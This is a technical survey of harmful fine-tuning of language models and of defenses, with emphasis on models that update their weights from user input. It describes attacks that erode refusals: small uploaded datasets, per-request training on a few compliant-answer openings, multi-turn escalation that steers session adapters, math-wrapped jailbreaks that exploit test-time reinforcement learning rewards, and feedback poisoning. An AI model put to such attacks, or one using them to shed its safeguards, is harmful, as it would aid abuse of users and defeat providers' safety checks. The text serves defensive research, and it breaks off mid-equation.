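# Defenses against harmful fine-tuning when a model learns from its users' inputs

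## Fine-tuning services and models that learn from user input

Companies train large language models in stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text from a very large corpus, which includes plenty of harmful material. Safety training, also called alignment, later teaches the model to refuse requests for things like malware or instructions for self-harm. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, usually to make the model good at a particular job. Fine-tuning can also undo the refusals. Researchers call it harmful fine-tuning when further training, malicious or accidental, makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests.

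Companies that keep their model's weights (the numbers that determine what the model outputs) on their own servers first faced harmful fine-tuning through services that fine-tune the model on customers' files. A newer kind of system updates its weights while in use, based on what users type or how they react to its answers. Researchers designed nearly all the published defenses for services that fine-tune on customers' files.

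### The upload service

In fine-tuning-as-a-service, a provider trains its own model on a dataset that a customer uploads, then serves the result to that customer. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, splits the service into two stages. First the provider aligns a pre-trained model through supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning from people's judgments of its answers. Then it trains the aligned model on the customer's dataset. The provider usually does not repeat the safety training afterwards, because training on a large safety dataset again for every customer costs too much and may damage the skill the customer paid for.

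OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how a customer fine-tunes a model. The customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each a prompt with the output the customer wants. OpenAI trains the model and then tests it on 13 safety categories, each with its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, it closed the self-serve platform to organizations that had never used it. From January 6, 2027, existing customers will be unable to start new jobs, though tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes much the same service, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models,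 several of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku as models that customers can fine-tune.

The training itself is simple to write down. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, take a dataset of $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user's request $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. Starting from the aligned weights $\theta$, training looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ that minimizes

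$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

This is a next-token loss. The model predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss is large wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The request is included as context, but the loss is computed only on the answer.

Providers often avoid changing all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter consists of two thin matrices whose product $BA$ the model adds to $W$, so there are far fewer numbers to train. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA is cheaper and needs less data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. An adapter is also easy to store for one customer or to discard, which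 makes it a natural choice for systems that learn from a single conversation.

### The threat model

A threat model defines what an attacker can and cannot do. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the user controls only the uploaded data. The provider controls the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the upload. A share $p$ of the uploaded examples is harmful, and the other $1-p$ is ordinary task data. The framework also covers entirely benign uploads, where $p = 0$.

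In practice, customers control some of the training settings. Google Cloud's customers can set the number of epochs (passes over the dataset), the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. In 2023 OpenAI's customers could choose only the number of epochs. Some defenses depend heavily on such settings.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a malicious customer might want to frame the provider, since the harmful answers come from the provider's servers and the provider may be liable for them. Qi and colleagues assume the attacker simply wants a model without guardrails. Huang and colleagues think that customers more often have no malicious intent, but collect harmful examples without noticing and have no way to filter them.

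Qi and colleagues were one of several groups to report the problem in October 2023. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, gave each 330 harmful requests, and had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers received the worst rating. After five epochs on ten harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, 88.8% did. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty or a hundred. The ten-example run on Llama-2 took only five gradient steps.

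The training data does not need to contain harmful text. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out harmless requests with an eager opening phrase. After fine-tuning on these, up to 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to harmful requests got the worst rating. One epoch of training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share of such answers from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a slightly smaller effect. These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Later defenses respond to the qualitative result that a little further training can weaken refusals, whatever the trainer intended.

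Benign datasets differ in how much they raise harmfulness, though. When Huang and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model only on SST2, a set of film reviews to be labelled positive or negative, its harmfulness barely changed. The task presumably explains part of the difference from Alpaca, since labelling reviews is not much like following instructions. The learning rate may explain another part, because the researchers chose one low enough to keep harmfulness from rising much. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more when training on Alpaca. A system that trains on a single user message has a batch size of one, so it may be at greater risk, but this is a guess because the smallest batch they tried held 16 examples.

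When Huang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the film reviews, harmfulness rose with $p$ while accuracy on the reviews barely changed, so a customer checking only the task would see nothing wrong. The model's loss on its original safety examples went up, which looks like forgetting. Its loss on harmful answers went down, including answers to questions it had never trained on. A defense might therefore try to preserve the safe behavior or make the harmful behavior harder to learn.

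For either, researchers generally assume that the provider has two datasets of its own. The provider uses the alignment dataset, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers, to teach or restore refusals. It uses the harmful dataset, which pairs harmful requests with harmful answers, to simulate an attack while building the defense. In a fair test, these harmful examples are separate from the attacker's, because success against examples used to build the defense is weak evidence that it would stop other attacks.

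Two numbers describe how well a defense works. The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful test requests that a classifier judges harmful, so lower is better. Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's performance on the customer's task. It is needed because a defense could achieve a low harmful score simply by preventing the model from learning anything. Some papers report a GPT-4 rating instead of the classifier's share, which makes their figures hard to compare. Studies of attacks more often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) also reports a stricter "best of ten" version, which counts a request if any of ten sampled answers is harmful. This figure will normally be higher than the plain rate for the same model, so a best-of-ten result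 of 40% is not equivalent to a harmful score of 40%.

### Updating the weights on user input

Until recently, a deployed model did not learn from its users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before evaluation, users get the same model that evaluators tested. This is still true when a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, since that only adds text to its context and leaves its weights unchanged.

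Test-time training does change the weights, on the inputs the model receives while in use. In the simplest version the user's text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is the training data. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the system moves the weights $W$ a little in the direction that would have made the prediction better:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, \nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}), \qquad \ell_t(W) = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1};\ W),$$

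where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It is the same kind of loss as in a fine-tuning service, except that it now falls on the user's own words. There is no desired answer anywhere in it.

One reason to train a model on its inputs is that they can be long. Standard attention, the mechanism by which a model refers back to earlier text, takes more compute per token as the text grows. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) have the model compress what it reads into its weights instead. They take one training step per batch of about a thousand tokens and update only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. They freeze the rest for stability and to save compute, not for safety. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, their model ran 2.7 times faster than one with full attention. Other researchers use test-time training to improve reasoning or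 to help a model pick up a task from a few examples.

What happens to the new weights afterwards matters a great deal for safety. There are three cases.

The system discards a per-request update after answering the request. Suppose someone pastes in a long lease and asks which clauses let the landlord end it early. The model trains briefly on the lease, answers, and returns to its original weights, so the next person uses the unchanged model.

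A session update lasts until the end of one user's conversation. For example, a chatbot that takes a training step after every message might adapt to the notation of a student's statistics course by the tenth question, then lose that adaptation when the student closes the chat. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this setup. The service answers query $q_t$ with the adapter built up so far, $\phi_{t-1}$, and then computes $\phi_t = U(\phi_{t-1}, q_t)$, where $U$ is the update rule. The model never trains on its own replies, so whoever chooses the queries steers the adapter. The paper shows that an attacker can use this to weaken refusals.

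In a shared update, the provider makes a lasting change to the model based on many users' input and serves the changed model to all of them. The Oxford authors imagine a coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights shift as programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The code-editor company Cursor runs a similar system. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for its Composer model and can release a new version as often as every five hours.

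The Oxford researchers warn that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights, whereas a harmful document can be deleted from a database. That seems right for shared updates, where the alternative is to go back to an earlier version and lose everything the model has learned since. The worry mostly goes away for the other two kinds of update, because discarding the adapter restores the original model exactly, so any harm has to happen within one answer or one conversation.

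### What the upload setting takes for granted

Defenses built for fine-tuning services depend on five assumptions about how training happens. There was little reason to state them when uploaded datasets were the only case to defend against. Each kind of user-driven update violates a different set of them.

| Assumption | Per-request update | Session update | Shared update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can inspect the data before training | Only while the user waits | One message at a time | Yes, in bulk and by machine |
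| Training is one run of known length | Mostly holds | Broken | Broken |
| There is time to work on the model before serving it | Broken | Nearly broken | Reduced to hours |
| One customer supplies the data and receives the model | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| The data are request-answer pairs | Usually broken | Broken | Usually broken |

The assumption that the provider can inspect training data is the easiest to adapt, because an automatic filter can always read a user's message before the system trains on it. With an uploaded dataset, the provider can also compare every example with every other, look for outliers and take a day to do it. A service that learns during a conversation has to decide about the second message before it has seen the tenth, which matters if the conversation escalates by small steps, as it does in the attack that Feng and colleagues designed. A provider that makes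 shared updates can collect a batch before training and examine all of it, but Cursor's batches run to billions of tokens, too many for people to read.

The length of training matters because researchers tune a defense to an expected number of steps, and a model that withstands twenty may not withstand two hundred. A per-request update usually takes a handful of steps, fewer than most upload jobs, but long inputs can take many more. In Tandon and colleagues' set-up, an input of 128,000 tokens takes about 128 steps, so the user controls the length of the run by choosing how much to paste. Within a session, the user can trigger as many updates as they want unless the provider caps them. Shared updates continue indefinitely, and each starts from weights that the previous one changed.

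Services also differ in how much time they have between training a model and using it. OpenAI runs its 13-category check in this interval, and any method that repairs a model after fine-tuning must run then too. With a per-request update, the user is waiting for the reply, so a repair that takes ten minutes is useless. Updates within a session allow a little more time. In the protocol of Feng and colleagues, the update follows the reply, so the service has as long as the user spends reading and typing. Cursor tests each new version before release, within the five-hour cycle. That is enough time for an automated evaluation, though probably not for a careful one by people.

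In the upload setting, a customer who strips the safety training out of a model damages only their own copy. Per-request and session updates also confine the damage to one user, though the harmful text may not be the user's own. A lease, for example, could come from a stranger who planted something in it. With shared updates, a single attacker can no longer set the harmful share $p$, because data from thousands of other people dilutes the attacker's contribution, but any damage that still occurs affects every user.

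There may also be no attacker. The Oxford paper describes a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who push back on a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the model gradually learns to give in, even though a filter would not flag any single piece of the data as harmful. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but it describes a counterpart, in a model shared by many users, to the effect Qi and colleagues measured with Alpaca.

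The last assumption, that training data consist of prompt-response pairs, was never true of the whole industry. AWS's *Model customization* offers training on preferred and rejected responses and on reward signals, as well as on prompt-response pairs. The research on defenses, however, deals mostly with pairs. A user's query comes with no answer, so a filter that looks for harmful answers in the training data has nothing to check. Cursor's data do contain answers, but the model wrote them, and users' reactions determine whether training encourages or discourages them. Some systems that update the model on each request are an exception because they let the user supply a few worked examples, which amount to a very small upload with no time for review. Antonelli and colleagues treat that case separately.

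Learning from user input also limits the attacker in some ways. A user who can only type messages cannot choose the replies the model is trained to give, which is the most direct control that uploading a dataset offers. The provider also keeps full control of the training algorithm, whereas Google Cloud lets its customers choose the number of epochs and the learning rate. The provider decides which weights can change, by how much, and whether a given message leads to an update at all.

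### Where a defense can act

Before the user's data arrives, a provider can change the safety training so that later training does less damage, as Vaccine and Booster do. During training on user data, it can mix in safety examples, as Lisa does, or freeze the parameters that seem responsible for refusals. After training, it can repair the model, which is called realignment. It can also screen harmful examples out of the data. Huang and colleagues count screening among the measures taken during training, but it requires no change to the training algorithm and raises different questions when the data arrives one message at a time.

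*SafeAnchor* (2026), which proposes a way to keep a model safe through a series of fine-tunings, observes that all earlier methods address adaptation to a single task. Their published scores therefore describe a model after one run on one dataset. Unless someone has tested the same methods on the fortieth message of a conversation, or after a month of shared updates, readers can only infer how they behave in those conditions.

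## How much updates on user input weaken refusals

Three studies from 2026 measured how training on user input affects a model's refusals when no defense is in place. One looked at per-request updates, one at session updates, and one at reinforcement learning on a stream of mixed prompts. In some cases refusals barely weakened, while in others the model answered nearly every harmful request. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model trained on answers or only on questions.

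### Updates for a single request

Antonelli and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 50 harmful requests, they trained the model for one, two, five or ten steps, sampled ten answers and then reset the weights. They used another model, Llama 3 70B, to judge whether the answers were harmful.

In the mildest setting, the model trained only on the request it was about to answer. With LoRA adapters, the average best-of-ten attack success rate rose from 4% to 17%. The 17% averages each model's result at the number of steps that did the most harm. At any fixed number of steps the average is lower, about 13% after one step and 6% after ten. A single request also shifts the measured rate by two percentage points, so the measurements are noisy, and picking the highest of four inflates the result somewhat.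 A second set of 100 requests gave a similar rise, so the effect is probably real, but 17% is a high estimate.

The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5 7B went from 2% to 38%, while Llama 3 70B went from 4% to 8% and Qwen3 32B stayed at 2%. The researchers trained the two larger models with settings reused from the smaller ones, so these results don't show that large models are safe from this kind of update. They suggest that settings tuned for the larger models might do more damage.

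Size helped much less once the attacker could supply training examples, as some systems allow. With five examples, the average best-of-ten rate reached 95%, including 94% for Llama 3 70B and 78% for Qwen3 32B. The examples contained only the beginnings of compliant answers and no harmful instructions. One example was often enough. Llama 3 8B, for instance, reached 98% after five steps on a single example. In a third setting, where the model trained on the beginning of an answer to the request itself, the average was 93%. On Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, training on the request alone had no effect, but the attack with five examples brought the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS to 100% after ten steps for under $2.

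Antonelli and colleagues also tested whether harmful examples work as well in the prompt. They showed the models the same five examples as earlier turns of a conversation, without training on them. The average best-of-ten rate was 11%, and five of the seven models refused every request, so most of the weakening came from the weight updates.

Training on examples from one category of harm, such as cybercrime, usually weakened refusals in the others too, with attack success rates above 85% for almost all pairs of categories. Qwen3 8B apparently learned to comply in general, since it also became more willing to answer harmless questions on sensitive topics, refusing 13% of them before the update and under 1% after five steps.

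These figures include a correction for broken output. A model that takes several training steps on one short text can overfit to it and then echo the prompt, repeat a phrase endlessly or produce gibberish. If such an output begins by agreeing to the request, a safety judge may classify it as harmful even though it contains nothing usable. To measure this, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken outputs to a benchmark of 300 answers that people had labelled. The judge had classified 273 of the 300 correctly (91%). It misclassified all 50 broken outputs, so its accuracy fell to 78%.

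The paper loosely describes this 13-point loss as the amount by which judges can overestimate attack success. The loss depends on how many broken outputs the researchers added, but in a real experiment the overestimate depends on how often the model produces broken outputs.

Their remedy is a second judge that decides only whether the text is a real answer. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is both real and harmful. The second judge caught all 50 broken outputs, whereas a set of simple rules caught 45. Anyone testing a defense needs this check too, but should report the broken outputs separately, because a defense that reduced the model to gibberish would look perfectly safe under this scoring.

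### Updates during a conversation

A multi-turn attack can succeed against a chatbot whose weights never change. Feng and colleagues therefore ran every attack twice, with the same user messages and sampling settings. In one run the model took a training step after each of the first eleven messages, and in the other its weights stayed frozen. The twelfth message contained the harmful request, and neither model trained on it. The model's replies could differ between the two runs, so the comparison measures the full effect of the updates, including their effect on the model's earlier replies.

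The tests used 100 harmful requests and four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. With greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next token, updates raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points on average. The best-of-ten rate rose by 22.25 points. It also rose for the two models that resisted best when frozen, from 20% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19% to 43% for Gemma-4-E4B.

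The researchers then kept the conversation the same but trained the adapter on other text. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Text used for the updates | Greedy success (%) | Best-of-ten success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen weights) | 34.25 | 43.75 |
| The attacker's own messages | 47.25 | 66.00 |
| Harmless messages on the same topic | 33.75 | 43.50 |
| Harmful messages on another topic | 34.50 | 48.25 |
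| Harmless instructions on other topics | 31.75 | 43.50 |

Each of the replacements removed nearly all of the rise, though individual models varied by up to 11 points in either direction. The last row is reassuring because its harmless instructions came from Alpaca, the dataset that weakened refusals when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on it. At least two differences between the experiments could explain the contrasting results. Feng and colleagues trained for eleven steps instead of a full pass over the dataset, and they used the instructions without the answers that comply with them.

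Updates also did not help every attack. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other published multi-turn attacks that keep explicitly harmful text out of the earlier messages. With one, updates changed success by at most 2.5 points on any model. With the other, the change in the best-of-ten rate ranged from a 16-point fall to a 4-point rise.

Updates can affect the last answer by changing the weights that produce it and by changing the earlier replies that the model rereads before answering. To separate these effects, Feng and colleagues combined the adapter from one Qwen3-8B run with the conversation history from another.

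| Conversation history | Original weights, greedy / best of ten (%) | Adapted weights, greedy / best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the frozen run | 59 / 67 | 66 / 71 |
| From the run with updates | 60 / 80 | 73 / 85 |
| None | 1 / 5 | 8 / 35 |

The adapted weights made harmful answers more likely with every history. The last row shows this most clearly, because there was no conversation to help the attacker. Discarding the adapter did not fully repair the session. With the original weights restored (second row), the history from the run with updates still gave a best-of-ten rate of 80%, against 67% with the history from the run with frozen weights, because some of the updates' effect remained in the earlier replies. This is one model and 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

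The adapter's effect was also narrow. Without any history, greedy success was 8% on the request that the session had been building up to, but only 2.1% on the other 99 requests, compared with 1% for the original weights. Antonelli and colleagues, by contrast, used a handful of examples to produce general compliance. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model learns about a subject from the attacker's questions but learns how to respond from the beginnings of answers.

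### Why some text does more damage

Feng and colleagues explain their choice of messages with a first-order approximation, meaning one that treats the effect of each small weight change as a straight line. Let $\phi_0$ be the adapter at the start of the session and $\Delta\phi_t$ the change made after message $t$. For a particular answer $y$ to the final request $q$, following conversation $C$,

$$\log p_{\phi_{11}}(y \mid C, q) - \log p_{\phi_0}(y \mid C, q) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{11} \big\langle \Delta\phi_t,\ \nabla_\phi \log p_{\phi_0}(y \mid C, q) \big\rangle.$$

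The gradient $\nabla_\phi \log p_{\phi_0}(y \mid C, q)$ is the direction in which a small change to the adapter raises the answer's log-probability fastest. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The inner product is positive if the update moves the adapter partly along the gradient, zero if it moves the adapter at a right angle to the gradient, and negative if it moves the adapter partly against the gradient. The total change is the sum of these contributions, one per message.

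Suppose the adapter had just two weights, and the gradient for some harmful answer were $(2, 1)$. Three updates on closely related messages move the adapter by $(0.1, 0.1)$, $(0.3, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$. Their contributions are

$$0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, \qquad 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, \qquad 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,$$

which add up to 1.5. Since $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, an answer that had a probability of 1% now has one of about 4.5%. An update of $(0.1, -0.2)$ on unrelated text would contribute $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$, even though it moves the adapter further than the first update did.

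Suppose the gradient of a refusal's log-probability is $(-1, 0.5)$. The three updates together moved the adapter by $(0.6, 0.3)$, so the log-probability changes by $-0.6 + 0.15 = -0.45$. The refusal's probability therefore falls to about 64% of what it was, even if none of the messages mentioned refusing.

The reasoning comes from *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examines why training on a question should improve the answer. One step of plain gradient descent on a question $x$ changes the weights by $\eta \nabla \log p(x)$. This makes the answer more likely when the gradients for the question and the answer point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. Hu and colleagues computed this inner product on Llama-3.1-8B for 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs and found it non-negative in 98.75% of the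 batches. Feng and colleagues use the same update rule and extend the idea from good answers to harmful ones, but they infer the signs of the inner products from the success of their attack. Hu and colleagues' figure comes from batches of ordinary questions, so it does not establish what happens for a single harmful question.

Changing the order of the messages partly tests the formula, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the first eleven messages, updates still added an average of 19 points to the best-of-ten rate, but reversing the messages cut the gain to about 9 points. Sending the final request at every turn should have produced very well-aligned updates, yet it changed the rate by at most 2 points on three of the four models. Presumably the conversation history counteracted the updates, since it could contain up to eleven refusals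 of the same request. The formula holds that history fixed, and it also becomes less accurate as the updates get larger.

Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that choosing examples whose gradients conflict little with safety only partly protects refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compares fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples with fine-tuning on the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety. In one of its conditions, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 83% with the random examples and 54% with the selected ones.

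### Rewarding the most common answer

In the experiments described so far, the model learned to predict text that somebody else had written. With reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives rewards for some of them. Test-time reinforcement learning doesn't require the correct answer to assign these rewards. The model answers the same question many times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The system then changes the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

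This helps on mathematics if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. On a harmful request, the same procedure can reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. If a model refuses 60% of the time and every answer counts as either "refuse" or "comply", refusing would win a vote among 64 samples more than nine times out of ten, and each win would make the next one more likely. If the model instead complied 60% of the time, the procedure would make it comply more often.

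In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on a mix of competition mathematics problems and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They did not reset the weights during training. These runs lasted 350 steps instead of the usual 250, so that each model trained on as many mathematics problems as it did in the runs without jailbreaks. They measured the attack success rate on jailbreaks that the model had not trained on.

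Across five models and three sets of jailbreaks, the attack success rate after training fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. It rose from 82% to 94% for Qwen 1.5B, on a set of jailbreaks that already worked well against it. Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whatever behavior dominates at the start, but their own results don't fit this neatly, since Qwen 0.5B answered 74% of the jailbreaks in the same set before training and none afterward.

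The way the system counts votes probably explains this. It takes the last token of each answer as the vote, which is sensible when answers end in a number. Refusals tend to end alike, while the endings of harmful answers vary widely. If 16 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 48 all end differently, refusal wins with 16 votes because every other ending gets only one. Khattar and colleagues give the same explanation for why safety increased more than harmfulness. The apparent safety benefit may therefore depend on a vote counter built for mathematics, and a system that grouped answers by meaning could easily reinforce compliance instead.

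Harmless prompts had the opposite effect. When the researchers replaced the jailbreaks with 50 everyday instructions, the attack success rate rose by 2 to 16 percentage points for all five models, including from 4% to 20% for Llama 3B. Training on mathematics alone had made little difference in most cases. Ordinary instructions did not weaken refusals in the experiments of Feng and colleagues. They may have done so here because the model was rewarded for its own helpful answers.

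An attacker can also exploit the reward directly, by joining a harmful request to a mathematics problem so that the model earns its reward while complying with both. For Llama 8B, this raised the attack success rate on a separate set of jailbreaks from about 1% to 45%. The attack did not work with every combination of model and jailbreaks. Withholding the reward whenever the winning answer was not a number prevented learning from plain jailbreaks in the case shown, but not from the combined prompts, because those did produce a number.

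Even the runs that made models safer left them worse at mathematics than normal training did. Llama 3B scored 31.5% on the mathematics problems after normal training, but only 18% to 22% when the stream included jailbreaks. Llama 8B fell to zero with one set of jailbreaks. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems.

Majority-vote training is also less predictable than the word "amplification" suggests. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this training on multiple-choice questions and found that the model settles on one answer to each question. When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance in the first few votes can lead the model to settle on the slightly less likely one. In the question sets used for 300 steps of training, once an answer reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it. The paper did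 not study refusals, but if the same holds for them, a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with a type of harmful request could settle on complying by chance. A defense would then have to act early, before the model settles.

### What a defense has to withstand

A defense has to work from the first training step, because Qwen2.5 7B answered every harmful request in at least one of ten attempts after a single step on five examples. Training only an adapter is not enough protection, since most of these results come from adapters. A filter that looks for harmful answers would find none in Feng and colleagues' attack, but one that screened the messages flagged every attack.

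A good result before the update is weak evidence of safety afterwards. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) demonstrates this with a Llama 3.2-3B model deliberately trained to be fragile. It behaved safely until a single update step on harmless data made it much less safe. Normal training may rarely produce such a model, but a provider that tests only the original weights could not tell whether it had one. Tests of a defense should therefore include updates, along with a frozen copy for comparison. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the attacks already succeeded on 44% of requests (best of ten) with frozen weights, and protecting the updates would not prevent those successes.

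It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to commercial systems, because most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and all had open weights. The sessions were also short, with at most eleven updates. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations for up to 101 turns and found that the share of safe replies kept falling beyond the early turns, but it studied the effect of conversation, not of updates. It is not known whether the extra harm from updates also grows over a hundred messages or levels off.

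The biggest gap concerns updates shared across users. Khattar and colleagues came closest to testing these by letting changes accumulate over a mixed stream of prompts, but the prompts came from fixed datasets and nobody served the model to users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a model that learns from many people's upvotes and downvotes, and found that one user could implant false facts and insecure coding habits that would then reach everyone. In their experiments with invented facts, the attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 feedback records, a far larger share than one person would have in a popular service. They cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which would make dilution by other users' feedback a weaker protection. They did not test whether such feedback could also teach a model to stop refusing.

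## Vaccine and Booster, which harden the model in advance

Vaccine and Booster change only the provider's safety training. The provider hardens the model once, and later updates run as they would without the defenses, whether they train on an uploaded file or a user's message. This suits a model that learns in real time, because the defenses add no delay while the user waits and don't require anyone to inspect the data.

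Vaccine and Booster both prepare the model for a disturbance of limited size, though, and there appears to be no published test of either on per-request, session or shared updates. Readers can only infer the defenses' effectiveness in these settings from how they work and from what happened when researchers trained hardened models for longer.

### Vaccine: refusing with shifted embeddings

Each layer of a model outputs a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the next layer takes as its input. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how far these embeddings move when a model trains on user data. They trained an aligned Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples, and ran the alignment dataset through the model before and after this training. The higher the share of harmful examples, the further the embeddings moved and the higher the harmful score. They call this movement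 harmful embedding drift and conjecture that it breaks the model's refusals, since a drifted embedding may no longer carry the right information about the request.

Changing the weights directly causes drift. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and training changes the matrix to $W + \Delta W$, the output becomes $Wx + \Delta W x$, where $\Delta W x$ is the drift. Vaccine adds artificial shifts to the embeddings during safety training, so that the model learns to give safe answers even when its embeddings have shifted.

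Let $\epsilon = (\epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_L)$ be the shifts added to the outputs of the model's $L$ layers, and let $\mathcal{L}(w, \epsilon)$ be the loss on the alignment dataset with those shifts in place. Vaccine looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ \mathcal{L}(w, \epsilon).$$

The inner maximization finds the shift, of total size at most $\rho$, that most damages the safe answers. The outer minimization adjusts the weights so that the model still gives those answers under that shift.

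Finding the worst shift exactly would be expensive, so Vaccine treats the loss as a straight line near the current embeddings. If $g_l$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer $l$'s embedding, a shift changes the loss by about $\sum_l \epsilon_l \cdot g_l$. For a given total size, this sum is largest when the shift points along the gradient:

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\, \frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\|g_1\|^2 + \cdots + \|g_L\|^2}}.$$

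For example, if two layers have single-number embeddings with gradients 3 and 4, the combined gradient has length 5. With $\rho = 2$, the shifts are 1.2 and 1.6, which raise the loss by about $3 \times 1.2 + 4 \times 1.6 = 10$. Applying a shift of 2 to the second layer alone would raise it by only about 8.

Each training step therefore takes two passes through the model. The first runs a batch of alignment examples as usual and computes the gradients $g_l$. The second runs the same batch with the shifts added, and the system updates the weights with the gradient from this pass. This roughly doubles the time safety training takes, but most of the extra time may be unnecessary. In one test, applying the shift at only one step in a hundred raised the harmful score by just 0.6 percentage points. T-Vaccine, a later variant described in *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), saves memory by shifting only selected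 layers.

The direction of the shift matters. With random shifts of one size, the harmful score after fine-tuning was 56.0% and accuracy on the film reviews dropped to 73.8%. With worst-case shifts at $\rho = 2$, the harmful score was 49.0% and accuracy was 93.6%. Increasing $\rho$ to 10 lowered the harmful score to 44.2% but also reduced accuracy by another 4.6 points.

In the main test on Llama-2-7B, with 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, Vaccine reduced the harmful score from 55.2% to 48.2%. The largest reduction was 9.8 points, when 5% of the examples were harmful. These improvements are modest, and the Vaccine-trained model was not very safe to begin with, scoring 43.8% before it had seen any user data.

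### Booster: making harmful training slow

Vaccine uses only safe answers, while Booster also uses the provider's harmful dataset to simulate the first step of an attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) designed Booster so that harmful training lowers the model's loss on harmful answers more slowly. Training on film reviews alone raised that loss slightly.

Let $f(w)$ be the loss on the alignment dataset and $h(w)$ the loss on the harmful dataset. Booster minimizes

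$$f(w) + \lambda \left[\, h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right) \right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of harmful training. Dividing the gradient by its norm gives the step a fixed length $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on this drop.

For small steps, this is a penalty on the size of the harmful gradient. Write $g = \nabla h(w)$. A first-order approximation gives

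$$h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) \approx h(w) - \alpha\, \frac{g \cdot g}{\|g\|} = h(w) - \alpha \|g\|,$$

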